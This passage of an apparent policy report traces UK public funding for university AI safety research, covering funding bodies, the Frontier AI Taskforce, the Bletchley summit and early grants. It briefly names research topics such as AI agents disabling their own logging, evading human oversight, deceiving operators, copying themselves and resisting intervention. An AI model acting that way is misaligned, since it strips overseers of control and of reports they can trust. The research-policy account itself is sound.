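# UK government priorities and university AI safety funding, from the 2023 Frontier AI Taskforce to the AI Opportunities Action Plan

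## How does UK public money reach a university AI safety group?

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, failure or loss of human control. Companies that build AI do much of this work, and university groups do some of it. In the UK, those groups rely on public money as well as charities and company gifts. Between April 2023 and October 2026, the country had three prime ministers, Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, whose governments variously presented AI as a source of growth, a danger and a matter of national security. Several of these changes came with large sums of money. Whether a university group could get any of the money depended on which public body held it and how much say ministers had over that body.

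### Four labels for research on AI's harms

Funders use four overlapping labels for this kind of research. The label matters because funding calls usually name a topic and exclude work outside it.

AI safety research covers misuse, failure and loss of control. A typical project tests whether an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) will switch off the logging of its own activity to finish a job. Alignment research is the part of AI safety research aimed at making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A typical alignment project trains a small model to follow instructions and checks whether it still follows them in situations its training didn't cover.

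In UK policy since 2025, "AI security" has meant the study of AI risks that relate to national security and crime, such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons. A typical project measures how much further an untrained person gets with a cyber-attack when a chatbot helps. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the largest public funder of research, uses the term "responsible and trustworthy AI" for work on fairness, accountability, reliability, law, ethics and public trust. Lawyers and computer scientists might examine whether a hospital's triage software treats ethnic groups alike, and who is responsible for its mistakes.

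Some projects fit more than one label. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) lists loss of control, "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight", among the risks that a cyber security bill might address. A group that monitors AI agents can therefore make a case for either safety or security money. The hospital project would be hard to justify as security work.

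### Who sets the budgets and who passes them on

The Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at a time in a Spending Review and adjusts them at the annual Budget. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) held the science and AI budgets from February 2023 until July 2026, when Burnham broke it up. Science went to a renamed business department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), and AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). Burnham also appointed Kanishka Narayan as the first AI minister of cabinet rank (law firm Akin Gump, *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister*, 2026).

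The three public bodies that matter most to a university group are UKRI, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and the AI Security Institute. According to the National Audit Office's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025), DSIT and its agencies spent £14.2 billion in 2024/25, of which £10.02 billion went through UKRI and £31 million through ARIA. Ministers do not choose ARIA's programmes. The AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside government, moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office in the July 2026 changes. It says it has £66 million a year, and it employs more than 100 technical staff. UKRI spends about 150 times as much, though most of that spending has nothing to do with AI.

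The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of UKRI's seven research councils, funds most academic AI research and had a core budget of £640 million in 2025/26. *2025-26 budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* (UKRI, 2025) explains that the secretary of state divides the total among councils and main programmes, on the advice of UKRI's board. The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 wrote into law the Haldane principle, a convention that decisions on individual proposals are best taken after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, usually by other researchers. A minister may therefore decide that UKRI should have an AI programme and how large it should be, but not which university groups receive grants from it.

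English universities also receive a block grant from Research England, another part of UKRI. Research England's core budget was £2.36 billion in 2025/26, and a formula sets each university's grant based on the volume and quality of its research. None of this money is earmarked for AI safety, but it helps pay for the professors and buildings a group needs before it can apply for other funding.

### Five routes to one group

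A hypothetical Cambridge group of one professor, two postdoctoral researchers and three PhD students studies how to detect AI agents that conceal what they are doing.

The group can start with an open application to EPSRC on a topic it chooses. According to EPSRC's *Standard research*, staff check that the proposal falls within the council's remit, at least three reviewers comment on it, and a proposal with enough support then usually competes with others before a panel. The University of Cambridge's *EPSRC standard research grant, Nov 2023* (2023) said that the scheme had no upper limit on value or length, and that EPSRC would pay 80% of the full economic cost, which includes a share of buildings, administration and the professor's salary. If the full cost is £1 million, EPSRC pays £800,000 and the university has to find £200,000 elsewhere, for instance from its block grant. Most awards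 are smaller. The National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025) put the mean competitive UKRI grant at £0.5 million in 2022/23.

In a themed call, UKRI first publishes a subject, a sum and a deadline, and the group then fits its ideas to them. If the call is about AI in public services, the Cambridge researchers might propose to monitor agents that handle benefit claims. Reviewers still judge the applications, and EPSRC's *What happens after you submit your proposal* describes independent assessment of individual applications as a legal duty. Government priorities affect the earlier choice of the call's subject.

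A grant from the AI Security Institute suits the group's subject better. The Institute lists alignment among its research areas, along with control, which it defines as overseeing AI systems "even if they are somewhat misaligned". It says it can "mobilize" more than £15 million in grant funding, a looser term than "spend". Even if all the money went to British universities, it would pay for about 30 grants of UKRI's average size.

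Under a government contract, the Institute or a department buys specific work from the group. The buyer might need 200 tasks by March that test whether an agent can copy itself onto another computer. The group quotes a price, delivers the tasks and sends an invoice. The buyer defines the question, and the contract sets out who owns the results and whether the group may publish them. Such work can pay a researcher's salary for six months, but it is a poor basis for a research programme because the next contract may be on an unrelated subject.

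In-kind support brings no cash for the group to spend as it likes, but may be worth more than a grant. It takes three main forms:

- Computing time: the group applies to use the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the publicly funded supercomputers for AI work. It shares them with the Institute, which has priority access.
- A seconded professor: a member of the group works inside government for a year or two while remaining a university employee, and the government covers the salary. The group gains contacts and knowledge of unreleased models, and loses a supervisor for the period.
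- A funded PhD place: a centre for doctoral training, meaning a university centre with money for several yearly intakes of students, pays a student's fees and living costs. EPSRC also distributes some doctoral money among universities by algorithm, without a contest between projects.

### What ministers can redirect, and how fast

Contracts and Institute grants are the easiest to redirect, because the money comes from budgets inside government and the Haldane provisions of the 2017 Act apply to UKRI, not to the Institute. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, gave the Institute an additional £120 million in a single announcement (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). A signed grant or contract still binds both sides, so a change of policy affects only the next round of awards. Computing time is also easy to redirect, since officials can change the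 rules of access to an existing supercomputer in weeks, though a new machine takes years. Secondments are short and few, and either side can let them lapse.

Themed calls take longer. According to DSIT's *UKRI Framework Document 2025* (2025), ministers can set UKRI's priorities, approve its strategy and ask it to run extra programmes. They can also issue formal directions, but DSIT undertook to use these proportionately, for example over serious financial mismanagement, and to stay out of UKRI's detailed affairs "unless national interests so require". The larger obstacle is that, as UKRI explained, nearly all of a year's budget has already been legally committed, published in funding calls or announced by ministers when the financial year starts. UKRI therefore often prefers to adapt existing schemes to a new priority, which is quicker than starting a programme.

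AI also competes with ministers' other priorities. The National Audit Office counted 105 policy papers published by 13 departments between 2021 and 2024 that gave UKRI a role or relied on its work, and found that nobody in government had combined or ranked these requests.

Open applications and PhD places are the slowest to change. Most project grants run for two to four years, and a doctoral centre admits students over several years, each of whom needs about four years to finish. At the end of March 2025, DSIT and its agencies had £21.7 billion of commitments they could not cancel, or 34% of their budget for the following four years. The National Audit Office attributed £12.1 billion of this to UKRI grants. A minister who wanted fewer projects on fairness and more on loss of control would have had to wait for much of that money to run out.

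Ministers can change the share of funding left for open applications. In November 2025 the science secretary, Liz Kendall, denied that reserving nearly a fifth of UKRI's budget for policy priorities broke the Haldane principle, as Times Higher Education reported in *Kendall* (2025). She had a good case on the wording of the 2017 Act, which protects the judging of proposals but leaves the choice of programmes to ministers. That protection does little to help a group whose subject is not a priority, because reviewers can only share out the money that has not been reserved.

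The October 2026 Budget shows that ministers can influence how research money is spent, but with a delay. The government said that UKRI would concentrate £1 billion on "big bets" in priority regional clusters. Coe (2026), in *The Budget*, an article for the news service Research Agenda, expected the money to come from UKRI's spending on government priorities and on companies, which would spare curiosity-driven research, but officials were still working out the details. Open applications have no such protection against cuts. The same Budget took a further 1% from departments' capital budgets, which include research. Coe estimated that this and an earlier cut would leave BIST, which gives most of its capital money to UKRI, with around £1 billion less over four years.

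### Announced, allocated and spent

Public money is announced when ministers name a sum in a statement, allocated when that sum appears in a budget for a particular body and year, and spent when the body pays it out. For a university group, it also matters how much of the spending went to universities.

In an invented example, a minister announces £30 million in March for research on safe AI agents. In July a press release introduces the programme's director, "backed by £30 million". In November the first funding call opens as "part of our £30 million investment". Adding up the three announcements gives £90 million, but the budget is £30 million over three years, with £5 million in the first. Recruitment runs late, so the programme spends only £3 million that year, including £2 million on its own staff and computing. Universities receive the remaining £1 million, of which the Cambridge group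 gets £150,000.

Such repetition is partly routine. Under the DSIT framework, UKRI must offer ministers the chance to take part in all significant funding announcements, and a single programme produces several. In April 2023, the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced the best-known sum in UK AI safety. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* repeated it in June, and a written statement to the UK Parliament did so again in September. Both later texts acknowledged that the money had already been committed, and the total remained £100 million.

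Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the package of 24 October 2026 at about £600 million. Four days later, Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) gave a total of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. The Treasury had presented the first package as a preview of the Budget, so the two totals overlap and adding them would count some of the money twice.

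Spending can also differ from the amount allocated for reasons that have little to do with research. DSIT spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024/25, but the National Audit Office attributed the largest part of the difference to exchange rates, and other parts to changes in the value of investments and assets. Totals from different accounts may not cover the same things. UKRI spent £10.02 billion in 2024/25, more than its published budget of £8.87 billion, partly because the budget excludes programmes that UKRI manages for government departments.

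Tracing money to a subject is even harder. In 2025 the National Audit Office found that UKRI did not routinely track which strategic areas its councils planned to fund, and that gaps in its data obscured about 15% of its grants. Since 2024 UKRI has been able to sort its spending by algorithm, but any figure for AI safety depends on which projects the person counting includes.

### Turning points, April 2023 to October 2026

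A dash means that no single sum of public money headed the announcement.

| Date | Event | Prime minister | Stated aim | Headline sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Government announces the Foundation Model Taskforce | Sunak | Build UK capability in large AI models and adopt safe AI | £100 million |
| June 2023 | Ian Hogarth becomes the Taskforce's chair | Sunak | Leadership in AI safety and development | The same £100 million |
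| September 2023 | Taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce | Sunak | Assess risks from the most capable models | The same £100 million |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit; launch of the AI Safety Institute | Sunak | Test advanced AI and study its risks | – |
| July 2024 | Labour takes office; DSIT gains the government's digital services | Starmer | Modernise public services | – |
| January 2025 | AI Opportunities Action Plan | Starmer | Economic growth and wider use of AI | – |
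| February 2025 | AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute | Starmer | Focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime | – |
| June 2025 | Spending Review | Starmer | Growth through research and technology | £86 billion for all public research, 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
| December 2025 | UKRI publishes its four-year budgets | Starmer | Fewer activities, closer to government priorities | £38.6 billion for all subjects |
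| July 2026 | Break-up of DSIT; Institute moves to the Cabinet Office | Burnham | Run AI strategy from the centre of government | – |
| 24 October 2026 | AI package ahead of the Budget | Burnham | Guard against AI threats and back British firms | About £600 million, including £120 million for the Institute |
| 28 October 2026 | Budget | Burnham | Support AI safety and British technology firms | More than £700 million for AI, overlapping with the 24 October package |

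## What was the £100 million taskforce set up to do, and how did it turn to safety?

Ministers first announced the Taskforce's £100 million as money to help Britain build and use AI. They went on to describe it repeatedly in 2023 as more than any other government was putting into AI safety.

### A plan for British AI

The UK government first promised the Taskforce in March 2023, in the Integrated Review Refresh, a paper on foreign and security policy. It was to be a group of government and industry experts who would "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models". Foundation models are general-purpose AI systems, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that developers train on huge amounts of text, images or other data. Sovereign capability means being able to build or run such models without depending on foreign companies. The group's first job was to present a mission for advancing the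 UK's AI capability. The description of its work did not mention safety.

The AI Council, a panel of outside experts that advised the government, already wanted testing to be part of the plan. Its April 2023 briefing listed seven purposes for a national capability in foundation models, with rigorous testing of what the models can and cannot do first and growth and productivity third.

Sunak and the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, added the £100 million on 24 April, in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. The Taskforce would spend it on infrastructure for foundation models and on procurement for public services, with the first public service pilots expected within six months. Ministers wanted public services to benefit from "sovereign" capabilities and businesses across the economy to adopt the technology. They cited research suggesting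 that broad adoption could triple the growth rate of national productivity. Tech Monitor reported that analysts hoped the Taskforce would call for a sovereign British language model.

Donelan promised in April that the Taskforce would prioritise the safety and reliability of models, because businesses and the public had to trust the technology before they would adopt it. A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, for example, needs to know that the tool works. The April announcement did not mention biological weapons, cyber-attacks or loss of human control.

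### June 2023: the same money becomes safety funding

In early June, on a trip to the United States, Sunak announced that the UK would host the first global summit on AI safety. The UK government's *PM urges tech leaders to grasp generational opportunities and challenges of AI*, published before his next speech, said the Taskforce would lead on AI safety in the UK.

On 12 June, seven weeks after the April announcement, Sunak (2023) told technology companies in *PM London Tech Week speech* that with £100 million for the Taskforce, the UK was dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government. He now treated public services as a separate part of his AI strategy, though he did not cancel the pilots or the infrastructure spending. The investments he listed under that part were £900 million for computing and £2.5 billion for quantum technology. He also announced that Google DeepMind,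 OpenAI and Anthropic would give early or priority access to their models for safety research, which gave the Taskforce work that few outsiders could do.

Six days later Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on AI's progress, to chair the Taskforce. The UK government said that safety research before the summit would be "a key focus" in the coming months. Adoption was still part of the announcement, since Sunak and Chloe Smith, then technology secretary, both spoke of growth. News coverage focused less on adoption. Reuters' *Tech entrepreneur Hogarth to head UK's AI taskforce* (2023) described a body that would look at AI's safety risks, while UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* (2023) mentioned opportunities but presented the appointment in the context of experts' warnings of human extinction.

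### September 2023: a research team for frontier risk

On 7 September the government renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Foundation model" describes a type of technology that can include small models for everyday office work, while "frontier AI" covers only the most capable systems. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said its mission was to build a research team inside government that could "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". It explained the new name by pointing to the risks: a model that writes software well might help with cyber-attacks, and one that models biology well might help someone make a biological weapon. Hogarth, who wrote the report, argued that a neutral body had to test for such abilities because companies would otherwise be assessing their own models.

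The new advisory board's membership reflected this mission. Three of its seven members came from national security, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a general practitioner, was appointed to speak about AI in frontline services. Her appointment was the main part of the report that reflected the adoption plan.

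Hogarth explained the change five days later to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, whose *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records the exchange. He said Sunak had told him to quickly build a research team that could help the government work out suitable guardrails for the technology. Baroness Harding asked whether the Taskforce was now about reducing risks and no longer about opportunities for the UK. "No, not at all," Hogarth replied, calling it "a sequencing challenge" in which the most urgent national security risks came first and work on opportunities would follow. When she asked how he meant to spend the money, he said primarily on recruiting expert researchers, whereas in April ministers had planned to buy infrastructure and public service technology.

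### Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

The Taskforce never moved on to AI's opportunities. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, announced on 26 October that an AI Safety Institute would take over its work. He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the least likely but most extreme cases, humanity could lose control of it completely. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet and that some experts thought it would never happen. The six months ministers had allowed for the first public service pilots had ended two days earlier. Sunak described several uses of AI in government, such as preparing papers for benefits tribunals, but did not link any of them to the Taskforce. He also promised £100 million, separate from the Taskforce's funding, to speed up the use of AI in treating previously incurable diseases.

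The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. Sunak had invited China as well as the UK's allies, arguing that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power. In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had planned ten-minute demonstrations for the first day on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Governments at the summit agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on AI's risks, and commissioned a scientific review, which the UK asked Bengio to lead. On the second day, a group of governments and companies agreed to collaborate on safety testing. South Korea was to host the next summit.

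Sunak launched the Institute as the summit closed. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its first task was to set up ways of testing the powerful models that it expected companies to release in 2024. The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, driving basic safety research and helping governments, companies and researchers share information. Evaluations were to start in four areas:

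- Dual-use capabilities: whether a model helps someone carry out a cyber-attack or acquire a weapon.
- Societal impacts: whether it gives biased answers, manipulates people or harms democracy.
- System safety and security: whether users can get round its safeguards or thieves can steal it.
- Loss of control: whether it can deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human attempts to intervene.

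The paper also said that the Institute would not regulate companies, certify any system as safe or decide on releases. The paper defined AI safety broadly enough to include psychological, social and economic harm to individuals. It used "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems themselves from attack. The term took on a broader meaning when the Institute changed its name in 2025.

Only one of the Taskforce's three core tasks, safety research and evaluation, moved to the Institute. The other two, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the UK's AI capabilities, stayed in DSIT as "policy functions". The paper gave no budget for either, although both were closer to the purpose ministers had announced in April. Only seven weeks earlier, Hogarth had told peers that work on opportunities would come after safety.

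The government had also not decided whether to pursue a sovereign model. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the Lords committee on 28 November that the government saw the advantages of one in principle but would wait for evidence before choosing between a British model and other companies' products.

### Why the purpose changed

Ministers were reluctant to call this a change of direction. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) of 28 November, the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, put it to Camrose that the government's March white paper on AI regulation had stressed innovation, and that the emphasis had moved to safety once the Taskforce existed. Camrose first objected that safety and innovation were a false choice. When she asked again, he said "I do acknowledge that", but attributed the difference to the white paper's tone, which had perhaps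 stressed innovation at the expense of safety. The change at the Taskforce went well beyond tone, since the planned spending was different and two of its three tasks had gone elsewhere.

Donelan kept to the argument she had made in April. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter to Stowell on the day of the launch, she wrote that the Institute would "pave the way for increased adoption" by making advanced AI safer. In December she told MPs that the benefits of AI were the reason for addressing safety, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). The government still wanted adoption, but the body that held the £100 million no longer worked on it directly.

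Sunak explained the turn to safety as a response to experts' warnings. In June he referred to warnings from AI's pioneers, and in October he quoted the statement in which hundreds of experts called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. The timing supports his explanation, since the statement came out on 30 May, less than two weeks before he first described the £100 million as safety funding. He had already described the money this way when he announced Hogarth as chair, which suggests that the appointment was more a result of the new purpose than its cause.

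Hogarth gave the more practical reason that many leading researchers had left universities for private companies, which were judging the safety of their own products. When he arrived in June, DSIT employed one researcher in frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April. Hogarth credited Rajkumar with influencing many of the government's efforts to invest in frontier AI safety.

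The summit also pushed the Taskforce towards safety. Sunak wanted the UK to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, which Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) described as an offer to host a global regulator. Given that ambition, the government needed work to present at the summit in November. Hogarth told peers in September that, with seven weeks until the summit, the Taskforce had to concentrate on safety as it applied to national security. Camrose later said that the government had talked so much about safety because of the work on the summit and the Institute.

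Matt Clifford chaired ARIA, advised ministers on the Taskforce from April, became vice-chair of its advisory board and represented Sunak in preparing the summit. These posts gave him access at almost every step, but it is harder to tell how much he changed Sunak's mind. Camrose's officials gave some of the credit to the AI Council, which the government had disbanded that year. Stowell said the government had let the impression spread that the council had failed to warn ministers about large language models. Camrose denied that the council had failed and called the impression unfortunate.

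### Extreme risks and present harms

Critics thought the government was paying too much attention to catastrophes that might never happen and too little to harm that AI was already doing. In September, Harding pointed out that the Taskforce's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and asked how it would protect vulnerable people in everyday life. Natasha McCarthy responded to Sunak's October speech in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Academy responds to Prime Minister's speech on AI*. She welcomed the summit but called for action on "the real short-term risks that AI already poses" as well as longer-term ones. Another expert told the Science Media Centre it was hard to see how the government could put safety first while urging people to adopt tools whose safety it admitted was unknown.

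Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge and a former member of the AI Council, complained to peers that public discussion hardly mentioned existing research investments such as the £30 million hub for responsible AI, which the government had announced at about the same time as the safety summit. He also asked why the Ministry of Defence wasn't doing the security work.

Critics also objected to the Bletchley guest list because most of the AI companies present were large. Camrose replied that these firms were the closest to producing frontier models. Sunak argued that even unlikely disasters deserved attention because the consequences would be so serious, and promised that the Institute would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. Hogarth had asked for patience with the Taskforce when it was 11 weeks old, and by the end of October it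 had recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in evaluating the social harms of AI models. Officials also pointed to a central risk team in DSIT that dealt with all AI risks, not only those of frontier models.

The founding paper supports part of this reply, since bias and discrimination were within the Institute's remit from the start. The government gave less detail about staff and budgets. When the Bishop of Leeds asked in November whether the Institute employed ethicists, Camrose did not know. An official said the Institute would need to involve them, and another official could not give the central risk team's budget.

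### What the government promised outside researchers

In April 2023 ministers offered universities nothing specific. Sunak spoke in June of a new partnership between academia, AI companies and government, and the Taskforce then began bringing in individual academics. Yarin Gal became its research director while keeping a post at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan its research before the summit. By the end of October the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations, including the non-profit Redwood Research and the security firm Trail of Bits, but no universities.

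The Institute's founding paper offered academics more. In it, the government complained that advanced AI was "too often kept out of reach of academia and civil society" and promised to involve both. The Institute would form partnerships with leading academics, ask for their views on its first research agenda and build on existing UK work, including UKRI's programmes on responsible AI. The government also said that the Institute would try to work closely with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, and that academics could use the new AIRR supercomputers.

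According to the paper, the Institute would concentrate on research that others in academia or industry could not do or were not doing. It might therefore be less interested in supporting a university group with an established line of work than one that wanted to test an unreleased model and needed the government's help to do so.

None of these promises came with a grant scheme, a sum or a deadline. But the government did commit to continuing the Taskforce's 2024/25 funding for the Institute every year until the end of the decade, as long as the Institute could show it still needed the money. Camrose put this at about £65 million a year, or £400 million in total.

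## Where did the £100 million go, and what reached universities?

DSIT's main budget and performance documents do not show how the Taskforce and the Institute spent the £100 million. Contract notices and a list of grants identify about £7 million of spending. Up to £3.4 million of that was for projects led by UK universities, which probably spent most of it after the period the £100 million covered.

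### What DSIT published

In April 2023 the UK government described the £100 million as "initial start-up funding". The best evidence of how long it had to last is in the Institute's founding paper, where the government promised to repeat the Taskforce's 2024/25 funding each year. The original money therefore probably ran until March 2025. Camrose put the yearly amount at about £65 million. If the £100 million covered only 2023/24 and 2024/25, about £35 million was left for the first year, and anything the Institute bought after 31 March 2025 came from later budgets.

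The government also counted the Institute's funding towards its record research and development spending, which was due to reach £20 billion in 2024/25. The money therefore counted as public research spending whether or not any of it went to universities.

In the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023), Hogarth promised that the Taskforce would follow the same financial rules as the rest of government and that its spending would be "accounted for in the usual DSIT annual report and accounts". The performance overview and financial review in DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024) list the summit and the Institute among the department's achievements but give no sum for the Institute. They divide the department's spending into broad categories, such as £226.7 million for the digital, broadcasting and media sectors. The review of achievements in DSIT's *Annual report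 and accounts 2024–25* (2025) describes the Institute's new name and a new team on criminal misuse, again without a sum.

DSIT (2024) told Parliament, in a memorandum on its 2024/25 budget, that other departments had transferred money to it to support the April 2023 announcement. This suggests that at least part of the £100 million came from existing government budgets rather than new funding. DSIT also reported that several departments had increased their contributions to the Institute by £6.5 million from the previous year, but it didn't give the total contributed. The memorandum still used the April 2023 wording about helping the UK to "build and adopt" safe AI, eight months after the tasks closest to that purpose had moved out of the Taskforce.

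Other official figures are too broad or cover something else. In December 2023 the research minister, Andrew Griffith, told Parliament that the government had spent more than £2.5 billion on AI in a decade, according to PublicTechnology's *Government has spent £2.5bn on AI in past decade* (2023). DSIT's monthly lists of payments above £25,000 can help to trace a particular supplier, but a researcher's monthly pay is too small to appear in them.

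The Bletchley summit cost DSIT £27.7 million in 2023/24, according to the department's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. DSIT did not say whether this came from the £100 million. If it did, the two-day summit used more than a quarter of the money and left the Taskforce only about £7 million for everything else that year. This is possible, since a small team in its first months could have managed on that amount.

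### Researchers and partner organisations

Hogarth had told peers he would spend the money mainly on expert researchers, and he recruited them quickly. DSIT had one frontier AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. A later written answer, republished on the website Parallel Parliament, put the Taskforce's team at 14. In *Third progress report*, Hogarth (2024) counted 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and planned to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the number at more than 30 in May.

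Salaries for these researchers would have used only a small part of the budget. If each cost £150,000 a year, including pension and overheads, 30 of them would cost £4.5 million, or 7% of £65 million. The £150,000 is an assumption, and the Institute also had to pay for managers, officials, computing and outside work.

The outside work went first to organisations that already tested AI models or had skills the Taskforce lacked. By the end of October 2023 it had 11 partners:

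- Non-profits: ARC Evals, Redwood Research, RAND, the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for AI Safety, Apollo Research and OpenMined.
- Companies: Trail of Bits, Faculty, Advai and Gryphon Scientific.
- Universities: none.

The Frontier AI Taskforce had named six of its partners in September. Apollo Research and OpenMined had joined by its second progress report, according to a summary by techUK (2024), a trade association for technology companies. Not every partner won a contract. The Collective Intelligence Project, for example, lent the Taskforce its two founders to design tests of AI's social effects.

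The summit deadline helps explain why the Taskforce chose these organisations. ARC Evals, which later became METR, had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. In September the summit was only eight weeks away, and few university groups could have offered a ready-made testing team that quickly. But the pattern continued after the summit. In February 2024 Hogarth reported that the network had grown to more than 20 organisations, and the three new ones he named, FutureHouse, Fuzzy Labs and Pattern Labs, were not universities.

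### Three contracts within the period

The earliest of three contracts that can be linked to the Taskforce or the Institute went to Faculty, a London AI company. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's contracts database, lists it at £487,325, running from 5 September to 3 November 2023. The government awarded it without competition, saying Faculty had a "unique capability", and described the work only as AI safety research services. The contract fell within the period covered by the £100 million, but it ended the day after the summit and the notice links to the summit's web page, so the money may have come from a separate summit budget.

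The second contract, worth £235,084, was for "tool-enabled bio evals", probably tests of how well AI models perform biology tasks when they can use other software. DSIT awarded it on 18 January 2024 to FutureHouse, a non-profit in San Francisco, and listed the United States as the place of work (DSIT, 2024). DSIT received one bid and held no competition because it believed only FutureHouse could supply the service "owing to technical reasons". The original money very probably funded this contract, since DSIT named the Institute as the user and the date falls within 2023/24.

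The third was much larger. In October 2024 DSIT hired Smarter Society to administer a fund for evaluations from outside suppliers. The Institute wanted to "massively increase" its stock of tests for dangerous capabilities, and was also studying when models refuse harmful requests and how users get round those refusals. According to DSIT (2025), the contract was worth £2.3 million, out of a possible maximum of £5.3 million, and ran from 21 October 2024 to 31 March 2025, the last day of the period that the £100 million seems to have covered.

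DSIT published the notice in October 2025, six months after the contract ended. The notice does not make clear whether the £2.3 million included the payments to suppliers or only the cost of running the fund, and it does not name the suppliers. University groups build many tests of this kind, so some may have received money this way. Finding out how much went to universities would require asking DSIT or Smarter Society.

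Together the three contracts come to about £3 million, or 3% of the £100 million.

### Academics on loan

University researchers joined the Taskforce and the Institute well before universities received grants. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, joined Gal as a research director in February 2024 and led the work on AI's effects on society. At about the same time, Krueger left after six months and returned to academic work.

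A fourth academic, Shahar Avin, came to run the Institute's grants from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where he was a senior research associate. CSER's *Shahar Avin leads new grant programme AI safety* describes his move as a secondment. None of the four announcements gives a sum or states whether the government reimbursed the academic's university for their salary.

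Even full repayment would have helped teaching more than research, because a university can replace a lecturer more easily than a supervisor whose students work on a specialised problem. The Institute's security rules would also have limited what the academics could share when they returned.

The international scientific review that Yoshua Bengio led after Bletchley also relied on academics. Its interim report, published in May 2024, involved representatives of 30 countries, and the Institute provided the secretariat. For the 2025/26 edition, DSIT awarded £720,000 without competition to Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded (DSIT, *International Resource*, 2025). Mila was to find and recruit the experts needed to deliver the report.

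That contract was due to run from June 2025 to March 2026, so it falls outside the original £100 million. It went to a Canadian institute, which made sense because Bengio chaired the report, though some of the experts may have worked at British universities. The best-known academic project to come out of Bletchley therefore did not give a British university a contract of this size.

### The first open grants

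Ministers announced the Institute's first open grant scheme 13 months after announcing the £100 million, and academics could not apply until autumn 2024. On 22 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, Donelan offered researchers up to £8.5 million to study how society could withstand the risks of AI, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. Applicants had to be based in the UK but could work with partners abroad. The scheme was open to universities, businesses, civil society groups and public bodies, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*.

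The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* put the first round at £4 million of the £8.5 million headline sum, enough for about 20 projects of up to £200,000 each, with the rest to follow in later rounds. Applicants had until 26 November 2024 to bid, and Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* gave February 2025 as the date for formal awards.

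More than 300 applicants competed for the 20 grants, so fewer than 7% succeeded. If all of them had asked for the full £200,000, their requests would have totalled £60 million, 15 times what was available. The AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* describes how it chose between them. EPSRC and Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that supports business innovation, led the assessment. More than 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel scored those, and the Institute made the final choice. Academics would have recognised most of this process from UKRI, except that a body inside government made the final decision.

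UK universities led 17 of the 20 projects. Oxford led three, Edinburgh and King's College London two each, and ten other universities one each. The Alan Turing Institute, the Health and Safety Executive's research centre and Newton's Tree, a health technology company, led the remaining three. At £200,000 each, the 17 university projects would have received £3.4 million. Some of that probably went to partners, since three of the projects included companies or foreign institutions.

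The grants lasted 12 months, according to *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a notice from C2D3, a data science centre at Cambridge. A grant could pay for a postdoctoral researcher and some equipment and travel, but it was too short to fund a PhD. The government had said in May that the most promising proposals could become longer projects, though universities had no promise of a second grant when they accepted the first.

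If the projects began in February 2025 and spent evenly over 12 months, the universities would have used about £0.6 million by the end of the financial year in March. They would have spent the remaining £2.8 million in 2025/26, when the Institute had a new budget.

### Why build the team inside government?

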